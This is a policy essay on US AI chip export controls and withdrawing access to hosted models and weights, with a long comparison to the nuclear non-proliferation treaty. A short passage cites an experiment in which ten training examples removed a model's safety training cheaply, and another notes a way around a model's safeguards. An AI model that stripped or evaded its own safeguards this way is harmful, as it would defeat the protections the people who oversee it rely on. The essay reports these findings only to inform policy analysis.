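Some Brazilians see a political motive. Igor Lucena, an economist associated with the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian research institution, thinks the listing reflects American displeasure at Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and its criticism of Trump's government. He told Galão (2026), in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*, that the listing could be among the harshest sanctions the United States has imposed on Brazil. Lucena does not speak for the Brazilian government, and a quarrel over technology regulation would not explain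 why the other four countries are on the list. But BIS has not explained why it chose Brazil, so it cannot easily dispel such suspicions.

BIS openly describes the rules as aimed at China, but governments dispute how far they must take part. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Anwar told the Malaysian parliament on 1 December 2026 that he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He said he would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

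The BIS rule controls chips going into data centres and computing power rented to Chinese companies. It does not ban Chinese investment or specify where factories must sell, so Anwar refused something BIS had not asked for in the rule. His concession also concerned something different, so it doesn't settle how Malaysia will apply the rule. He may have had wider trade talks in mind, since he mentioned existing agreements with the United States.

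His refusal still shows which terms Malaysia would resist. Rhodium Group interprets the framework's conditions on Chinese equipment as an attempt to tie growing AI hubs to American standards before China could make enough chips to compete. The Commission and Singapore mostly asked Washington to recognise that they were trustworthy. Anwar objected that Malaysia might have to turn away other investors, and a place in tier 1 would not have resolved that objection.

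### What governments did next

Thailand's government mostly complied. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to become a hub for sending American chips to China, and would examine companies more closely, especially data centres. Thailand had little to gain from defending a trade in diverted chips, and closer checks might help its own companies get licences.

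Malaysia both complied and bargained. Johari said that data centres wanting American processors must follow American rules, while Anwar defended his concession by telling parliament that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia was to develop its electronics industry. He mentioned a $15 billion Google project, and compared the American condition to a Saudi investor in Malaysian oil requiring that the oil be processed in Saudi Arabia. Malaysia has also asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's chip buyers so that it can enforce the curbs, according to a headline in The Straits Times. This request resembles Singapore's complaint about the FBI, since both governments want information that the Americans hold about chips in Malaysia and Singapore.

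On 6 December Anwar said he had told two ministers to meet chip manufacturers and assess the effect of the US restrictions on tens of thousands of workers. He had discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped to raise them with Indonesia's president. He said a common position among members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, would strengthen their arguments (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

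A common position may be hard to keep. Only four of ASEAN's eleven members are on the list, and Singapore has begun to discuss its own arrangements with Washington. If it obtains them, it will have less reason to press for general terms. The same thing happened with reactors, when the Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated separately and got different agreements.

A government can also keep computing power in the country by attracting American companies. Teo noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all continued to set up activities in Singapore, and promised to help them expand. The exemption for American-owned companies means that a country hosting them can still have large data centres. Its researchers and businesses would then rent from foreign owners who report their purchases to BIS.

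Brazil's planned supercomputer would give the country publicly owned computing capacity, but Brazil would still depend on American suppliers. Queiroz describes this as a contradiction in the country's policy of technological sovereignty. Lucena doubts that Brazil could import the most advanced chips from anywhere else, and thinks that without them it would be limited to AI products of low and medium complexity.

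China has offered an alternative since late 2024, when its foreign ministry announced an action plan to help developing countries with AI infrastructure, models and training. According to The Diplomat, governments might hesitate to accept because cooperating too visibly with China risked worse treatment from Washington, and because Chinese chips were inferior and scarce. Chinese models are easier to adopt than Chinese chips, since anyone can download DeepSeek's published weights. In their first responses to the November rule, the Southeast Asian ministers did not threaten to buy Chinese chips instead. Anwar, who wants Chinese investment to continue, called both Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, friends and partners while his government kept negotiating with Washington.

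## Can access to chips, remote computing or models be withdrawn from a state that breaks its word?

The governments on Washington's list have mostly asked how to get chips, but a supplier must also consider what it could do if a buyer broke its promise. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, but the CIRUS reactor it had supplied ran for another 36 years. Russia, by contrast, could delay Iran's Bushehr reactor in 2007 by withholding its first fuel. An AI supplier can partly choose how much control it keeps, because it can offer chips, time on chips located elsewhere, the use of a finished model, or a copy of the model's weights.

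### Four kinds of access

| Offer | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can see | How fast it can stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the recipient's territory | Control over training and use | Sales; anything else only through reports or inspection | New shipments within days; installed chips keep working | The chips, as they age |
| Remote access to chips elsewhere | Computing power without a data centre | Customer, number of chips, hours of use | Minutes | Models and data already copied out |
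| A model hosted by its developer | Finished abilities with almost no equipment | Every request and answer | Hours or less | Answers and finished work |
| A copy of the weights | A model to run and adapt in private | Nothing after delivery | Not at all | The whole model |

A chip supplier can suspend licences for new chips and refuse repairs and software updates, but these measures don't switch off chips that already work. Belfield's renewable electronic licence would make that possible, but it would also make owning a chip much more like renting one, and a buyer that wanted independence might look for chips without it.

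A company that rents out chips knows who its customer is and can usually tell when the customer is training a large model, since training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. It can end the rental in minutes, but the customer may already have copied the trained model elsewhere. Even a model with a trillion weights would take less than half an hour to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, so the supplier would have to act before the training run finished.

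The developer sees the most when a state uses a hosted model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company requires customer data for that model to be retained for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. That would help a supplier check that a state was keeping to agreed uses, but it would also leave a ministry's questions on a foreign company's systems for a month. After a cut-off, the state keeps the answers it has already received, which can be valuable, and it may have used them to train an imitation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that developers may restrict access for that reason.

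Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights, and the recipient can remove the model's safety protections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten specially designed training examples undid a model's safety training for under 20 cents. The attack also worked on a model hosted by OpenAI, but a developer can cut off an abuser's access to a hosted model.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours putting safeguards in the hardware. One method he lists keeps a model's weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. A developer could use it to place a copy in a recipient's own data centre, so that the recipient's data stayed there and the developer could cut off access by no longer issuing the key. The protection would have to withstand a government that had the machine in its possession and years to work on it,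 and if it failed, the recipient would have an ordinary copy of the model.

### Fifty thousand chips after a cut-off

Suppose a state owns 50,000 of the best chips on sale, breaks its agreement, and can buy no more, even to replace the 5 per cent that fail each year. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance doubles about every 1.9 years, a figure CSIS used for the shrinking country allocations.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Equivalent in the newest chips |
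|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 45,100 | 21,800 |
| 4 | 40,700 | 9,500 |
| 6 | 36,800 | 4,100 |

The failure rate is a guess. At 10 per cent, about 26,600 chips would be left after six years, which changes the last column much less than progress elsewhere does. Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, reports that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the price of computing power halves in a little under two years, in line with the doubling time.

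The stock would almost immediately be too small for the largest training runs, but the state could use it to train good models of its own for years. In Nvidia's current racks, 50,000 GB300s draw about 90 megawatts, while Belfield expects the largest possible run in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, some 55 times as much. Yet even 50,000 of the much older H100s, running at a third of their peak speed, would need about two weeks to do the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.

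A state can keep running models on the chips it already has until they break. Electricity for 50,000 H100s costs about $25 million a year before cooling, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, while the chips cost about $1.25 billion to buy. A commercial cloud company might replace them after four or five years to save power and space, but a state that couldn't buy new ones would keep using them.

Better software would also make the old chips more productive. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes takes from the same index. Cheaper hardware perhaps halved the price, so the remaining 140-fold drop came from smaller models, better software and competition on price. A state under a chip embargo would still benefit from much of that if it could get newer models.

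So the stock of chips would lose more than half its relative strength in two years but still do ordinary work after six or more. A power reactor cut off from new fuel stops at its next refuelling, usually within two years. The difference matters most if the supplier fears what the state will do with the chips it already has, because those chips are most powerful relative to everyone else's on the day it breaks the agreement. This is O'Keefe's worry about members that take the benefits and leave.

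Smuggling would reduce the effect of a cutoff. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that is at least 6,400 chips, more than twice what our hypothetical state would lose to breakage in its first year. One such network could replace the broken chips, but keeping up with the growth of states that can still buy openly would take far more smuggled chips.

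### One evening in June

Withdrawing a hosted model is quicker. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and Fable 5 was the version Anthropic sold to the public, with extra safeguards. By late that night, Amazon's cloud unit had reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

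The order covered only foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not separate foreigners from its other users at short notice, so American customers lost the models too. A supplier that wanted to punish one state would need to know which accounts belonged to that state, including those of subsidiaries and resellers.

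Officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards; no government had broken a promise. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that rival models could also find. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

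The legal basis for withdrawing access is less certain than the engineering. In June, Commerce issued an order that treated using a hosted model as an export, an interpretation Mayer Brown calls novel. The order went against BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing and two later ones, and BIS's November rule avoided calling chip rental an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant the missing power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. If such a suit succeeded, Washington would need a new law before it could cut off a foreign user of an American model in the same way.

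### Who was let in

Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos for two months when the government intervened. In early April it gave about 50 organisations an early version, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements first, and each looked after code whose failure could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

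The Financial Times reported that the newcomers included Samsung, the payments network Swift, the settlement company Euroclear, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the newspaper's list of 14 countries "friendly to the U.S.". All but India and Switzerland had been in tier 1 of the diffusion framework. The list is incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America. A private company choosing partners on security grounds had favored nearly the same countries as BIS.

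The organisations admitted to Glasswing gave undertakings to Anthropic, but their governments gave none. Kenya could not have secured access for its banks by making promises to Washington. Glasswing is therefore a poor model of a bargain between states, though it is the closest real example of tiered access to models.

Those without access soon complained, and the loudest complaints came from rich countries. In April the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, said that "all relevant institutions" should have technology like Anthropic's Mythos model, to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, urged the EU to seek access because only some American banks had the model (Reuters, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). By mid-May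 EU banks still had no access, but Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators (Payment Expert, *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026).

British banks had similar trouble getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* appeared on 16 April 2026, but in July a government adviser cited the banks' lack of access as a reason for Britain to build its own AI, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The June order may explain part of the delay.

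ENISA's case moved more slowly than the Financial Times report implied. Only on 10 September did the EU confirm that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it, following a negotiation with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The earlier report either concerned Mythos Preview or was premature. Three months is a long wait in this field, where Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Those partners keep the repairs even if they lose access.

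Poorer countries had a different complaint. A rule that favours code affecting 100 million people will seldom admit a rural lender or a mobile-money operator. FinDev Gateway (2026), which serves organisations working on financial services for the poor, found it unclear whether Glasswing's protections would reach such firms, and expected models like Mythos to put developing countries further behind on cyber risk. Anthropic's defence is that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release, and that each new user adds to the risk of theft or misuse. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, which leaves the company to decide the order in which they get access.

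### A payment or a share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) distinguishes three things to share: resources such as computing power, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. The motives it discusses include economic development, poorer countries' wish to direct their own technology, and the giver's diplomatic interests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it for the point that leading states might share to enlarge their market, and adds that sharing could persuade states far from the frontier to sign a safety agreement.

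Whether withdrawal makes sense depends on why the supplier shares access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two justifications for sharing. One is that everyone bears some risk from AI and should therefore share the gains. The other is that sharing is half of a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which, roughly, users of genetic resources pay the countries that supply them. A supplier can stop sharing with a partner that breaks a deal. It has a weaker case for cutting off people who are owed a share because they bear the risk, since they still bear it after their government breaks its word.

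*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative. Member states and development programmes would pool money to acquire or build AI systems, adapt them for groups that companies neglect, and distribute them. If the Collaborative hosted the models, one supplier government could not so easily cut off a recipient for reasons of its own. But the Collaborative would still depend on whoever supplied its chips and on the country that housed them.

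Recipients are requesting more than finished models. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked the UN's dialogue on AI governance to promote access to computing resources, data and skills as well.

### Does withholding still hurt?

A state that loses access to a hosted model can often find another. When ENISA received Mythos 5, it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. A second American supplier protects a customer if the first refuses service, but not if the US government blocks access. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. By that estimate, withholding such a model is a strong threat for less than a year.

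Published weights further weaken the threat of withdrawal, since no government can cut off a model that a state has already downloaded. The best open models now come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American ones by some months. Gomes treats the February 2026 release of the Qwen3.5 family, which included compressed versions that run on local machines, as a sign that access no longer requires a huge data centre. A tax office or school system that lost an American model would lose a few months' progress and have the trouble of switching. Cyber defence is an exception, because an attacker with the newer model may find flaws that a defender with the older one has missed.

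Chinese hardware is a much weaker substitute. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes. ByteDance's plan to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia suggests China has had little capacity to spare. A Chinese cloud company could probably rent a cut-off state enough computing power to run models for that state's ministries. Supplying tens of thousands of good chips every year would be harder while Chinese buyers are competing for them.

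A supplier can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but the customer can replace most of what it lost. Chips are harder to replace, but the supplier can withhold only future deliveries. It therefore has the most leverage over a state that wants to keep expanding its computing capacity, such as a Gulf monarchy building a data-centre industry, and little over one that is content with what it has.

Gomes warns that heavy use of this leverage also harms the supplier. If a state loses access with no supervised alternative, its users may turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or models that nobody monitors. His evidence from smuggling is good. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff used forbidden AI tools, but evasion by employees is weak evidence of how governments behave. The supplier would still stop seeing the state's requests, which were its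 best evidence of what the state was doing.

### Why a state might prefer to own

A country that uses a service a foreign government can end in one evening depends on that government, however cheap the service is. Gomes argues that falling prices do not remove this dependence, because a country that rents cheap models still sends its data through foreign providers. The June order supported his argument. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* that Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic. A European data centre would not have secured access by itself, since the order also required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a country.

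Owning chips is safer but expensive. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI projects, and advises them to focus on using AI productively. A smaller purchase might be enough. Two thousand H100s would cost about $50 million and could run open models for essential services if a foreign supplier withdrew. The rest of the time, the government could use better hosted models and keep its own chips in reserve, much as the IAEA keeps a fuel bank to reassure reactor owners.

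Yearly deliveries could give each side part of what it wants. Suppose a supplier sends 10,000 of its newest chips each year for five years, then stops because the recipient has broken the agreement. If no chips failed, the recipient would have about a third less computing power after one year than if deliveries had continued, and 56 per cent less after two. It would still have enough to run its hospitals, but not enough to remain among the countries that train large models. However, the threat to stop works only if the recipient believes the chips would otherwise keep coming, so the supplier would have to commit to deliveries several years ahead.

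## What did the nuclear treaty have that the AI offers lack?

NPT members had some reason to expect the terms of access to last, because one treaty set out what they gave up, what they kept and who would verify compliance. Most AI offers have come from a single government or company, which can change the terms. Six features of the treaty are weak or missing in those offers.

| Feature | In the NPT | In the AI offers so far | How serious is the gap? |
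|---|---|---|---|
| A defined act to forgo | Making or acquiring a nuclear explosive (Article II) | Mainly passing chips to China | The hardest to close |
| A telltale material | Highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium | None | Permanent, though chips can be counted |
| A neutral inspector | The IAEA (Article III) | American officials and private assessors | Repairable over years |
| A stated right | Peaceful use (Article IV) | Licences | Repairable, at some cost in speed |
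| A promise by the privileged | Disarmament talks (Article VI) | None | Repairable if the leaders are willing |
| Consent and a way out | Signature, reviews, withdrawal (Articles VIII to X) | Listing by Washington | Repairable, and exit may be safer |

### An act to forgo

Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The last four words cover devices meant for peaceful digging, which could also destroy a city. Members lost little when the treaty banned these devices along with the bomb.

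An AI agreement could likewise ban a kind of training run whatever its purpose, as Scher and colleagues propose. This would mean giving up far more, because large runs also produce the models that hospitals and programmers use. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they fear human extinction, but a government that doubts the danger would see no benefit in the ban.

A limit on training also has to fall over time. The IAEA's 8-kilogram figure for one plutonium bomb has stood for decades, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026). At the slowest rate, a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations four years from now would produce as capable a model as a run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ would today, and sixteen H100s could complete it in under two weeks. At the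 fastest rate, developers would reach that point in about a year.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods too. They note that the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and they would have inspectors interview them. The NPT never required its members to stop research in part of a science.

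The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise that threshold to 10²⁶ because the leading companies' training runs keep growing. The threshold does have to rise with those runs if it is meant to identify the leading companies. If it is meant to identify dangerous models, it has to fall as they take less compute to train. Negotiators would have to decide which purpose the threshold serves before debating the number.

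Training is also only one source of a model's ability. A model can do better by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it works repeatedly on each question. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add checks on how developers and their customers use the finished model.

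Another approach is to define the danger directly. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz and a co-author, concludes that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent and suggests "if this, then that" commitments. Developers could continue until tests revealed an agreed dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and would then have to stop or add protections. This ties the limit to what people fear. But Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so the trigger would have to be set well below the ability that could do the damage.

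The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a dual-use technology differently. Chlorine purifies water and also kills people, so the convention defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. Toxic chemicals count as weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted uses and holds amounts that fit those uses. An AI agreement could copy this wording, but compliance would be harder to check. Chemical inspectors can at least compare a factory's stocks with its business, whereas a model isn't used up, and its owner can switch it from a permitted purpose to a forbidden one by typing a different request.

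A ban on military AI would go further than the NPT did. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosives but lets states build nuclear-powered submarines, which Australia plans to acquire. Suppliers also use AI in their own armed forces and are unlikely to give it up in exchange for a customer's promise. Narrower limits are easier to agree on. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is clear but hard to verify, and it could not serve as a condition for supplying chips to Kenya or Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons.

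A promise not to pass chips to a rival is the easiest to define and check, which helps explain why Washington asks for it. But it protects one side in a contest. Most NPT members could agree that another country's bomb would make them less safe, but many governments see no comparable harm in a chip reaching Shanghai. Washington has also weakened its case by allowing some H200 sales to China in return for a share of the money. Governments do not currently fear the same kind of AI. If they came to, they could probably write a workable definition and revise it as the technology changed.

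### A material that gives its owner away

In January 2023 IAEA inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60 per cent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. The sample gave inspectors a specific discrepancy to investigate and other governments a reason to worry, though it did not prove that Iran was building a bomb.

Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few uses besides weapons. Naval reactors and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium, and France separates plutonium to make new reactor fuel, but an inspector can ask a state with no such reactor why it wants the material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast this with AI in *AI and the A-bomb*, where they write that a system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist design a nerve agent. They overstate the contrast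 by writing that making bomb-grade uranium and separating plutonium have no peaceful purpose.

Nothing comparable happens to a chip. Software that monitors power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The owners of the data centres cooperated in those tests, and nobody has systematically tried the method against an owner who disguises the work. Even if the software were perfect, it would show an inspector only that someone was training a model, not what the model was for.

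One study in Hatz's later review draws on the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Suppliers could try to do this by, for example, selling chips with slow connections between them, which run models well but train large ones less efficiently. DeepSeek's success with such chips suggests that this would raise the cost of training without preventing it. AI's lack of a telltale material is a lasting disadvantage, so inspectors would have to rely more on counting chips, interviewing staff and testing models.

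### An inspector who can disagree

On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, the agency's largest funder, said it had. The United States invaded two weeks later, and its own search afterwards supported ElBaradei. The agency could not stop the war, but a government accused by the leading nuclear supplier had a body other than its accuser to examine the accusation.

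Brazil has nobody like that. BIS has published no evidence for listing it, and no outside body can examine BIS's reasons. If BIS cleared a country too easily because its government had invested in Texas, no outside body could review that decision either. Beyond export controls, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

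The IAEA's independence has limits. The United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget, and a state can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023. The agency had no model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. An AI agency might take as long to gain real powers, and the tools it would most need are the least developed. Chips that meter their own use would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to put into service in sufficient numbers.

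Ansari studied 20 ways to govern models in use. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a capable state running its own data centre. Until one is, such an agency could still do useful work by counting chips. Gomes also proposes that regional bodies under the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, carry out checks, so that the countries being inspected have some part in inspecting. A neutral inspector therefore depends less on new technology than on whether the US government would accept a finding it disliked.

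### A right and a permission

A refused customer can cite Article IV, though the article doesn't oblige any supplier to make a particular sale. American officials have had to argue for decades that their restrictions are compatible with it. BIS doesn't have to justify its restrictions to Malaysia in this way, because Malaysia has no agreed text to cite in a complaint.

The terms of the AI offers can change more quickly than the treaty's. Malaysian companies have faced three American policies in less than two years. A bank lending for a data centre that will take two years to build would reasonably want to know which policy will apply when it opens. Washington could offer more certainty without a world treaty by signing chip agreements like its nuclear 123 agreements, with published conditions, a fixed term and review by Congress.

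Permissions have one advantage over a treaty, which is that they can be changed faster. Amending the NPT requires the approval of a majority of its parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board, and the treaty has never been amended. Even a treaty with an easier procedure can be slow to change. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added that family of chemicals to its control lists, but the change took effect 27 months after the attack. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, it would fall about twelvefold in that time.

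An AI agreement would therefore work better if the treaty stated the right to buy and the grounds for refusing a sale, and a technical body revised the thresholds every few months. Smaller states might object that whoever set the thresholds would in effect control the right to buy. They could insist on votes in the technical body, though the leading suppliers would probably want a veto.

### What the privileged states promise

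The five nuclear-weapon states have a poor record of complying with Article VI. The world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of the cuts came from dealings between Washington and Moscow. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China is building more weapons.

Even so, the promise has been useful to states without nuclear weapons. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent and agreed to other commitments, including completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. Governments signed the ban on time, though it has still not entered into force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. States without weapons got much less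 than they wanted, but they had a promise to bargain with, and the 1995 extension needed their agreement.

Washington's chip terms impose no requirements on American AI, so a country could accept every safeguard and still watch American companies train the systems it feared most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that treats the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning. Under that plan, the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to the same study, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further.

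The leaders could start by accepting inspections themselves, which is a smaller step than disarmament. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, although the treaty would not require it. The United States could similarly let an outside body inspect its own cloud companies' data centres to the standard it demands in Malaysia. This wouldn't limit the most advanced models, but it would remove the complaint that only customers submit to inspection. Persuading the leaders to limit their training is much harder while each expects the others to continue.

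### Joining and leaving

States chose to join the NPT, although many did so under pressure. Its members meet for a review every five years and, according to Alvira (2026), hold preparatory meetings in the three years before each one. These meetings can force little, but they let states such as Ireland and Egypt question the nuclear powers in public, whereas countries on the American chip list got only a comment period.

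Under Article X, a member can leave the NPT with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must explain those events to the Security Council. North Korea learned much of what it needed to build a bomb while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Plutonium made before a withdrawal remains usable for thousands of years. Chips lose most of their relative value within a few years, so a country that left an AI agreement and kept its data centres would become less of a concern over time. Withdrawal is therefore an easier problem for AI, as long as suppliers have not handed over the weights of a dangerous model.

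A government may also consent to a treaty it doesn't much want. The notes to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* list the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a benefit of joining. A government that joins mainly to avoid such a response has legally consented, but it will probably look for a way out.

### The case against the analogy

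In a June 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three reasons for rejecting non-proliferation as a framework for AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. AI has no input that suppliers can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium. AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere.

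Their point about gradual value is the most damaging to a bargain modelled on the NPT, because it helps explain why governments cannot agree on an act to forgo. No moment in AI resembles a first nuclear test, when a state plainly crosses a line. But gradual value also makes cheating less dangerous. One hidden bomb can change a war, while a few thousand smuggled chips make only a modest difference to a state's power, so an AI agreement could survive violations that would badly damage the NPT. Cheating would become more dangerous if someone built a system that gave its owner a decisive lead, a possibility Horowitz and Kahn consider unproven.

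Their claim about inputs is weaker. They concede that TSMC and ASML dominate the production of advanced chips, but argue that this will not last and that smugglers have already got around the controls. But suppliers would lose their dominance gradually, and a bargain might be worth making before they do. The more immediate threat to that dominance is that published models and better software let countries do more without the newest chips.

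Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards that nearly all countries accept. Aviation also makes access conditional. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of the international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico fixed the problems and regained its rating in September 2023. The United States made that judgement alone, as BIS did with Brazil, but it used a published standard that Mexico had helped to adopt. A country trying to get off the chip list would benefit from having such a standard.

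Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models produced by companies in 2023 and two by governments, so promises between states don't cover most AI development unless governments control their companies. They prefer rules about conduct, such as the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets through hacking, or the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres. These rules suit rivals that already have a technology, but they offer little to a country that wants chips and has none.

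*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that computing power limits who can do leading research, but that policymakers wrongly treat it as a measure of the risk that someone will build weapons. A small specialised model might help a weapons designer more than a large general one, and chip controls would mostly miss it. This is a good reason not to call a chip agreement a ban on AI weapons, though such an agreement could still slow the largest projects.

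Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds the same objections throughout: software is hard to monitor, private companies lead, the technology moves faster than diplomacy, and no AI disaster has united governments as Hiroshima did. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, offers warnings from past failures such as the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her argument is persuasive, but it justifies studying the nuclear case more than copying it. The 43 works do not measure expert opinion, because she left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI.

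### Replies from the other side

The best practical reply is that chips are physical objects and few companies make them. Belfield reports an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips, so governments could track those without interfering with phones, cars or washing machines. Chips give off no radiation and are easier to hide than nuclear material, but a dangerous project needs thousands of them. Another study in Hatz's review argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms control if negotiators focus on hardware and start developing the methods early.

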